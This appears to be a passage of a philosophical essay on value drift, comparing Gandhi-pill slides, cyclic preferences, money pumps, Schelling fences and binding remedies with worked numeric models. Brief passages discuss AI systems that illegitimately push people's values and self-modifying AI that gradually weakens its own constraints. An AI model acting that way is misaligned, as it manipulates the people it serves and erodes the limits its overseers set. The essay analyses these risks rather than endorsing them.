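Looking at every future shows what the clown's father's reasoning misses, but it doesn't distinguish Roy's case from Gandhi's. A Roy who stayed at the warehouse would be as pleased with his choice as the Roy at the wedding is with his. Likewise, a Gandhi who refused the pills would be as pleased with his choice as a Gandhi who took them all.

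### An average of several selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to give several selves a say. He treats a person as something like a corporation whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self is the chief executive, who relies on their own current beliefs but acts on a weighted average of everyone's values:

U(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a).

Here Uᵢ(a) is how much the self at time i values the world that option a would produce, αᵢ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If different options would produce different future selves, each of those selves judges only the world it would live in.

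An example with two pills shows why Pettigrew looks at this and not at whether the later self approves of the choice. A diner who takes the first pill will love lemon sorbet, love chocolate ice cream even more, and get the sorbet. A diner who takes the second will hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and get the chocolate. Only the second diner will prefer their dessert to the other one. But the first pill is obviously better, because the first diner gets a dessert they love.

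The proposal is attractive when neither set of values is objectionable. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension to effective charities, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. Both wishes are decent, and ignoring either would be odd.

Applied to the earlier model of Gandhi, the method gives definite answers. By the original's values, k pills are worth k − k²/10.5. To the Gandhi who has taken them, and is content with his new level of reluctance, they are simply worth k. If the original gives each man half the weight, the average is

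k − k²/21,

which is highest at ten or eleven pills instead of five.

If every later Gandhi gave half the weight to the original and half to the man who ends up living with the result, they would all agree to stop there. But Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend partly on how much two selves have in common, including their values. The original's influence would then shrink as his successors came to resemble him less. Pettigrew also gives weight to selves whose sacrifices benefit the person now, which might slow this decline, because the later Gandhis owe their fortune to the scruples the earlier ones gave up.

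The answer also depends on how we compare one self's satisfaction with another's. The other version of Gandhi's formula adds 10r without changing any ranking. With that version, an average that weights all the selves equally favours taking no pills, because every pill produces a man who gets less out of whatever he has. Pettigrew considers several ways to put different selves on a common scale, and for Gandhi the choice of scale could matter more than the choice of weights.

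Even with the right scale, the method can't explain why we judge Roy and Gandhi differently. If we gave the two chains the same numbers, they would have the same average, and the racist's disgust at the wedding would count as much as the pacifist's horror at the killings.

### A standard outside the chain

Most people can tell Roy's case from Gandhi's without averaging anything, because they start from the beliefs that race doesn't make Roy's teammates less worthy of respect and that murder is wrong, rather than from either man's preferences. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that facts, not our desires, give us reasons. On a view like this, the murderer has a reason to stop killing, whether or not he cares, because his victims would lose their lives.

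Douglas and Harman both rely on something of this kind. Douglas's third proposition assumes that an act can be good for more than the people who favour it. Harman thinks future gladness is a good guide when it reflects which choice would be best, and we can't check that without some idea of what is best.

It is hard to know what the standard requires. The preacher was presumably as confident about black governors as Gandhi is about murder. People who agree about the reasoning can still disagree about the result. Harman's other main example is a couple who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to be glad of the decision later. She thinks they reason badly and reach the wrong decision, since she considers it worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard agrees that the reasoning is bad but doesn't accept that deafness is worse, and thinks such parents may have decided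 correctly.

For some chains, there may be no right answer. Pettigrew considers it implausible that everyone ought to have the same utility function. An independent standard could rule out the murderer without settling the dispute between the wine drinker and the owner of the cellar.

### How the values changed

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, tries to judge whether a value change is legitimate by how it came about, without judging whether the new values are better. In one of her examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. In another, Elsa comes to love jazz because she belongs to a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable.

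Ammann suggests that the difference lies in self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Some cases fall in between, such as that of Finley, who never set out to like jazz but became obsessed with it because a recommendation algorithm kept showing videos about it. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and doesn't claim that self-determination is all that matters.

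A reader of her proposal tested it with a series of cases. A personality change caused by a metal rod through the skull looks illegitimate, and so does one caused by heroin. But antidepressants can also change what people value, so perhaps it matters that people take them voluntarily and know the effects. In the case of Gandhi's pills, Gandhi might sign a legal agreement to restrain his future self, knowingly setting up a conflict between them. The reader didn't know whether that would be legitimate.

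Gandhi's case does rather well if we judge it only by self-determination. Nobody forces the pills on him, he knows what each will do, and he can stop after any of them. Roy's case does worse, because he only wanted a pay rise and his workmates influenced him in ways he neither chose nor noticed. By this standard, we might approve of the changes that make Gandhi a murderer and have doubts about those that lead Roy to attend the wedding.

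Ammann could reply that the pills bypass Gandhi's judgement. Daniel hears something in the music that he had missed, whereas a pill makes murder more acceptable to Gandhi without showing him anything new about it. This is a good reply, and it fits the fact that Roy learned something and Gandhi didn't. But the cure that erratio offers to the depressed Charlie would also work without giving him any new reasons, and most people would want him to have it. And a Gandhi who was led to murder by reading a series of clever books would have used his judgement throughout, but he would still have killed people.

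Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes forbid changes with good results. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She also thinks that blocking legitimate changes does harm. Part of her reason, taken from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so should protect their ability to change their minds. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies both concerns to AI systems, which could push people's values in illegitimate ways or stop them from developing. Giving the first evaluator a veto over the end of the chain would guard against illegitimate influence but not against stalled development, and it would have kept Roy at the warehouse.

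## What stops each kind of chain, and why the remedies do not transfer

The veto that would have kept Roy at the warehouse would also have kept Gandhi from becoming a murderer. Whether the veto is worth having depends on what else could have stopped Gandhi, and what drawbacks that would have had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems well suited to those concerns. This definition fits the coffee drinker, whose concerns never change. To apply it to Gandhi, we also have to say which Gandhi's concerns we mean, because his do change. The coffee drinker has one set of preferences to deal with, while Gandhi has to do something about the people he will become.

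### Giving up a judgement

The most direct way to end a cycle is to reverse one of the judgements in it. The coffee drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If they decide that less sugar is better even when they can taste the difference, they will rank the cups one, two, three. If they come to prefer two lumps to one, the ranking becomes two, three, one. If they come to prefer three lumps to two, it becomes three, one, two. Each change ends the cycle but makes a different cup the favourite, so transitivity requires the drinker to change a judgement but doesn't determine which one.

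A tie between one lump and three wouldn't be enough, because it would end the cycle but still break transitivity.

Longer cycles can take more changes of judgement to break. In the spectrum-argument reading, the cyclic Gandhi's values never change, and he compares any two states by the gap between them. He prefers the state with more pills when the gap is ten pills or fewer, and the state with fewer pills when it is eleven or more. Suppose he decides that the sixth pill is a mistake. He still prefers seven pills to five, so the cycle continues without six. To make five pills his favourite, he would have to reverse the ten judgements that rank six to fifteen pills above five. Ten reversals would also be enough to make any other number from none to ten his favourite.

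### Choosing from the whole menu

Someone who doesn't want to give up any judgements can look at all the options together. Thoma uses a tournament rule that Gustafsson calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It forbids option A if the person prefers some option B both to A and to every option they like less than A.

For the cyclic Gandhi, the rule permits up to twenty pills and forbids more. It excludes twenty-one because he prefers no pills both to twenty-one and to every number he finds worse than twenty-one. It permits twenty because he prefers twenty to ten but doesn't prefer no pills to ten. The rule therefore excludes 80 of the 101 states, including all the most murderous ones, and he keeps all his judgements.

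But the rule doesn't choose among the remaining 21 states, and it permits him to take eleven to twenty pills even though he would rather take none. It also limits him to twenty only if he applies it just once. After twenty pills, he can no longer return to a state with fewer, and if he applies the rule again to the states that are left, it permits up to forty. Five applications could take him to a hundred. Gustafsson calls it "naive" to choose a plan from all those available without asking whether one will later abandon it.

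### Keeping to a plan

The cyclic Gandhi could also pick a stopping point and keep to it, which is called resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences. In one of the two most familiar versions, the person acts against their preference, and in the other they change it to fit the plan. The remaining four are meant to avoid both.

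On one view, adopting a plan makes a person unable to depart from it. Gustafsson thinks this is false, because people can break their plans. If the coffee drinker could lock themselves into keeping the one-lump cup, the lock would be an extra option that the trader never offered. The trader could add that option and charge for it, and if it cost two pence, the drinker would rather pay the original penny.

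In another version, the drinker has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that their all-things-considered preferences should already take this into account. The drinker might then say that they care about "one lump, having kept to my plan" as an outcome in its own right. Gustafsson finds this irrational too, because the drinker preferred three lumps to one even when they made the plan.

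In the last, more modest version, the person keeps to the plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the drinker, who does prefer to depart. It might help Elson's self-torturer, for whom several settings in a blurred region may be equally reasonable places to stop. But Gustafsson doubts that departing from the plan would be irrational even then.

These objections apply to arguments that cyclic preferences are rational. They don't show that someone who can't get rid of such preferences would be foolish to buy a cheap lock. The cyclic Gandhi would be much safer with one, but he would still have to decide where to put it.

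### What foresight does for Gandhi

The Gandhi whose values shift measures any loss from a new level after each pill. Judged by his original values, taking k pills is worth (k − k²/10.5) million dollars, so taking five is best.

Suppose the original Gandhi foresees that his successors will consider only the next pill. Taking the first pill then leads to taking all hundred, so he refuses it and gets 0. A reader of *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* similarly recommended treating the whole slope as one decision, as people do when they warn an alcoholic that there is no such thing as just one drink. This avoids disaster, but Gandhi also loses the benefit of the first five pills.

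Suppose instead that every Gandhi uses backward induction, that there are exactly 100 pills, and that refusing one ends the offers. We can start at the bottom. A Gandhi with one point of reluctance left takes the last pill, because he gains about 0.9. A Gandhi with two points left knows this, so for him accepting means losing both points for $2 million. By his own values this is worth 2 − 4/10.5, or about +1.6, and he accepts. If everyone below him would accept, a Gandhi with r points left gets

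r − r²/10.5,

which is positive as long as r is less than 10.5. Everyone from 10 down therefore goes all the way to 0.

The Gandhi at 11 would get 11 − 121/10.5, or about −0.5, so he refuses. Because he refuses, the Gandhi at 12 can take a pill knowing that his successor will stop, and the one at 21 can start a run of ten. The Gandhi at 22 would again lose eleven points, so he refuses too. The stopping levels are therefore the multiples of 11 from 0 to 99. The original Gandhi, at 100, takes one pill, which is worth about +0.9 to him.

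This result depends on where he starts. The number of pills he takes is the remainder when his starting level is divided by 11.

| Starting reluctance | Pills taken | Final reluctance | Worth, by his starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 | +0.90 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| 98 | 10 | 88 | +0.48 |
| 93 | 5 | 88 | +2.62 |

A Gandhi who starts at 93 gets the best possible result by his own values, and one who starts at 99 gets nothing, though the first is no wiser than the second. The seller can produce the same effect by changing the supply. If the original Gandhi, at 100, learns that there are only 93 pills, the stopping levels move up by seven and he takes five.

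Real people are also unlikely to predict their successors this well. The essay *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies Alexander's story to AI systems that edit themselves. It says that such a system would find it hard to predict how a change will affect its willingness to make further changes, because the changed version may be smarter and the effect might appear only many rounds later.

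### Fences and oaths

Backward induction cannot start if nobody knows which pill is the last. Gustafsson notes the same difficulty for infinite series of trades. In the model, the stopping levels must still be eleven points apart, but they could begin anywhere, which leaves eleven possible patterns. In one of them, the expectation that people will stop at 95 is enough to make the original stop there. 95-Gandhi refuses the sixth pill because he expects that taking it would lead to 84, which he thinks is slightly worse than staying at 95.

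This is close to what Alexander means by a fence. He proposes that Gandhi choose a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. When he applies the idea to his computer game, he compares stopping at midnight with giving up the only believable stopping point and probably playing all night. If he compared midnight with 12:10 instead, he would always choose 12:10.

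The fence works only while 95-Gandhi believes that a sixth pill would lead to the bottom. If he does, taking it looks about $765 million worse to him than staying put. But 90 is as round a number as 95, and if he thinks he could build a new fence there, going on looks $2.6 million better. Alexander acknowledges this problem, saying that the later Gandhi is eager to set up his own boundary at 90%.

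Gandhi may therefore need something stronger. Alexander suggests swearing an oath to take only five pills or, if Gandhi doesn't trust himself, giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the model, possessions worth more than about $905,000 to 95-Gandhi are enough if he considers only the next pill. If he thinks he could stop at 90, they must be worth more than $2.62 million to him. He has just earned $5 million, so he could leave $3 million of it with the friend, and he loses none of it if the threat works.

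The threat works because the pills change only Gandhi's reluctance to murder, so 95-Gandhi still cares about money. He is also still quite pacifist, so his friend can enforce the threat more safely than if it were set much further down the slope.

Another reader of Alexander's post has a more forgiving way to limit wasted time. He sets a timer for 20 minutes, and if he wants to continue when it rings, he allows himself 10 more, then 5, halving the time each round. However often he gives in, he can't waste more than 40 minutes. A Gandhi who allowed himself five pills, then two, then one would stop at eight, worth about +1.9. But each later Gandhi has to respect the halving rule, and he could find reasons to change it.

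Binding also has a moral drawback, because someone may have to ignore what the later person wants. In his Tanner Lectures, the economist Thomas Schelling describes the wounded Captain Ahab begging his men not to burn his wound with a hot iron. They ignore him. Schelling thinks it is hard to claim that, before the iron touched him, Ahab understood the stakes less well than we do. Similarly, if 95-Gandhi asked for his $3 million back, his friend couldn't excuse a refusal by saying that 95-Gandhi was confused, because he would be thinking clearly and would mean it.

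### Vetoes and caps

The replies to Armstrong's story of ever wider altruism include two kinds of veto. One reader suggested that an AI should treat changing a person's values like any other action. It would predict the final result, including the effects of all later changes, and wouldn't make the first change if the person as they are now would reject that result. If Gandhi's successors are sure to keep taking pills, this veto stops him from taking any.

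Another reader, moridinamael, suggested keeping Armstrong 1 available to approve each successor after hearing the successor's case. The original Gandhi could then approve five pills and reject the sixth, which is as good for him as binding himself.

The reader who proposed the first veto also objected that a profoundly racist person would never accept a less racist version of their values, even if that version came from knowing more and being less biased. The veto would be safe in one sense, but it would prevent moral growth. Vratko Polak compared Armstrong to children who notice that adults care more about work than play, and who look for a safe solution to "the problem of growing up". Another reader replied that adults may worry about work partly to keep the comforts they had as children. Some of the change may therefore be superficial, but it seems unlikely that all moral growth is.

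Lukas Gloor argued that Armstrong 1 shouldn't vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments for it. He imagined an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The man may not realise what his own values imply. A third reader, Carinthium, proposed a simulated debate between the first and last selves. Someone asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing. Carinthium would forbid any method that either side considered unfair, and accepted that some racists might remain unconvinced.

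A debate like this improves on a simple veto because it can separate what the later self has learned, as Roy had, from what a pill has changed. It would still block growth in people whom no argument could persuade, and Roy at thirty might have been one of them. Ten years of working with people changed his mind, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

The reader who proposed the first veto suggested, as a compromise, letting extrapolation go only two or three steps from the person's present values. This leaves some room for growth, but the result depends on what counts as a step. If each step is one pill, two steps are worth about +1.6 to the original Gandhi and three about +2.1. If each step instead takes the current Gandhi to his favourite level, five points down, two steps are worth about +0.5 and three about −6.4. Roy's fourth step was the wedding speech, so a cap of three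 would have stopped him just before it.

The reader would also allow the person's extrapolated values to raise or lower the cap later. This would bring back the original problem, because a Gandhi who had already taken his permitted steps would help decide whether to permit more.

Limiting the size of each step is a worse remedy. In *Schelling Shifts*, each version of an AI system is willing to weaken a constraint to 95% of its current strength. After two rounds, 90.25% of the original strength remains, and after fourteen, less than half. In the Gandhi model, Gandhi slides because each step is small enough for him to accept. He would be safer if the seller offered only packs of eleven pills for $11 million, because he would refuse the first pack.

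### Taking the money out of the decision

Gandhi could also refuse to be paid for changing his values. Each Gandhi in the model likes his own level best, so none would take a pill for nothing. If he were given the money unconditionally, he would keep it and stay at 100. But if the money comes only with the pills, this rule costs him the $2.6 million benefit of stopping at five.

The rule would have stopped Roy, who took the job for the money. It wouldn't stop Armstrong, because nobody is paying him, or the wine drinker, who would enjoy the course for its own sake.

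For the original Gandhi, the remedies compare as follows:

| What happens | Pills taken | Worth to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Every Gandhi considers only the next pill | 100 | −852.38 |
| Three steps of five pills, then a cap | 15 | −6.43 |
| The original refuses the first pill, or all payment | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps of five pills, then a cap | 10 | +0.48 |
| Every Gandhi uses backward induction over 100 pills | 1 | +0.90 |
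| Later Gandhis give in, but halve the allowance each time | 8 | +1.90 |
| The original binds himself at five, or approves each pill | 5 | +2.62 |

The last column uses the original Gandhi's values. 95-Gandhi would rank ten pills first, so the table is useful only to someone who has already decided that the original's judgement should count.

### Swapping the remedies

Making preferences transitive does not help the Gandhi whose values shift, because each version of him already has a transitive ranking with a clear favourite. The Uncovered-Choice Rule would select five pills for the original Gandhi and ten for 95-Gandhi, which are the stopping points they already prefer.

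Giving the first evaluator the final say does little for the cyclic Gandhi, because he is the first evaluator throughout. He approves all hundred pills if he has to approve each one in turn. Requiring him to compare each state with the start will stop him by the tenth pill, because he prefers no pills to eleven. But he can't say which of the permitted states is best, because he prefers one more pill to any number below a hundred, and no pills to a hundred.

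The effect of foresight depends on what the seller offers. When the pills come one at a time, both kinds of Gandhi judge each move by its distance from where they stand. The calculation is therefore the same for both, and backward induction makes them both stop after one pill. But suppose the seller makes three offers before Gandhi has taken anything, and stops as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay a fee and take no pills.
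2. Take eleven pills for $11 million.
3. Take five pills for $5 million.

With foresight, the original Gandhi, whose values would shift, refuses the fee and the eleven pills, then takes five, which he is happy to do for $5 million. The cyclic Gandhi would also accept five pills at the last offer. But he prefers eleven to five, so he would accept eleven at the second offer. He foresees this and prefers no pills to eleven, so he pays the fee. He would pay up to about $520,000 and gain nothing by it. This is the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed for people who look ahead.

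Gustafsson's objections to keeping a plan don't carry over unchanged, either. He can tell the coffee drinker that even when they made the plan, they preferred three lumps to one. He can't say the same to 95-Gandhi, because the original Gandhi, who made the plan, wanted to refuse the sixth pill. If the original had to change a later Gandhi's preferences to make the plan work, that wouldn't count against him, since his own preferences had no fault to begin with. But 95-Gandhi can complain that he is bound by someone he disagrees with, which the coffee drinker can't, because their tastes haven't changed since they made the plan.

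A binding contract that limits either Gandhi to five pills would stop him there. The original Gandhi, whose values would shift, has a reason to choose five because it is his favourite option. The cyclic Gandhi has no favourite, so he has the same problem choosing a contract as he has choosing a number of pills. He would pay a lawyer to replace a limit of five with a limit of eleven, then to replace eleven with none, and then to go back to five. A contract protects him only once he can no longer change it, and his preferences give him no basis for choosing which one to sign.

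### When both faults occur together

Williamson's video-game player has a paper to write, and his preferences over how many days to play are circular. Suppose that each day of play also makes him care less about the paper. If he only makes his ranking transitive, and decides that ten days would be best, by day ten he may have a new transitive ranking that favours playing on. He could instead ask a friend to take the console away on a certain day, but because his ranking is still circular, he will prefer another day to whichever one he names.

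He needs both remedies. He should first settle on a number, while he still has the values he started with, and then give the friend their instructions before the first day of play. If he waits until day five to decide, the game will already have changed his values.

A cycle that appears only later is easier to contain. Suppose the wine drinker's preferences are consistent at the start, but the course leaves them with circular preferences among three expensive bottles. If they set a firm spending limit before the course, a dealer could still sell them the same bottles in a circle, but only until they reached the limit.

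Choosing is harder when the change in values would itself remove the cycle. The coffee drinker could train their palate until they could taste every lump. They would then prefer the sweeter cup each time, so three lumps would be their favourite. They could also train themselves not to care about sweetness, and then they would prefer one lump. Either kind of training would make their preferences transitive, but they can't use their present preferences to decide which is better, because those are cyclic. They would need some other reason to choose, such as their dentist's advice.
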